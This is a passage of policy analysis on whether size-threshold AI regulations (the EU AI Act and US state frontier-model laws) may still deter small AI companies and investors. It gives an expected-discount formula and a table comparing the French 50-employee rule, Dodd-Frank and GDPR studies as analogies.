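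The studies are more relevant to the rules on uses and the EU's basic duties for general-purpose models than to rules for frontier models, because the first two apply directly to small companies. If those rules affect new models the way the studies found for new apps, researchers should check whether fewer small models are being trained in Europe than would have been without them.

Investment could still suffer under a law with high thresholds if investors expect lawmakers to lower them. The discount depends on how likely that is and what it would cost:

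discount = chance of coverage × share of value lost if covered

An investor who sees a 10% chance that a law will one day cover a startup and reduce its value by 5% should pay 0.5% less for it. A fall as large as the 39.6% in the GDPR study would be justified only if the investor thought that coverage was nearly certain and would eliminate two-fifths of the company's value. Investors may overreact to a law they haven't read, as many founders seem to have done with SB 1047.

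### Which mechanism each case supports

| Case | Mechanism it supports for AI | Important differences |
|---|---|---|
| French 50-employee rule | Companies may stay just below a threshold and innovate less | Thousands of French companies were near the threshold; few AI developers are, and they can cut compute cheaply |
| Dodd-Frank supervision | Officials may expect large companies' practices from exempt ones | Examiners visit small banks; no official inspects AI startups under the state laws |
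| Dodd-Frank debit card fees | An exemption can hold if the company in the middle treats small customers separately | Card networks could set fees by bank size; all of a developer's API customers use the same regulated model |
| EU sustainability reporting | Covered companies may pass their paperwork to exempt partners | Large companies had to report on suppliers; the state frontier laws don't require reports on customers |
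| GDPR and apps | Fixed costs can drive out small companies and discourage new ones | The GDPR covers the small companies themselves |
| GDPR and venture investment | Investors may pull back from companies that face new rules | Investors in most AI startups would be reacting to possible future coverage |
| GDPR and website suppliers | Customers may prefer large suppliers when they share legal risk | Websites shared responsibility for personal data; the state frontier laws don't make customers answer for a developer's breaches |

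For a startup that buys a model in the United States, the sustainability and supervision cases are the most relevant because they concern companies that a law exempted. Both produced extra paperwork, which officials could reduce while keeping the rules for large companies. Neither case provides a reliable figure for the cost. For a startup that trains its own small model in Europe, the app study is more relevant, although the AI Act's basic duties require less than the GDPR does.
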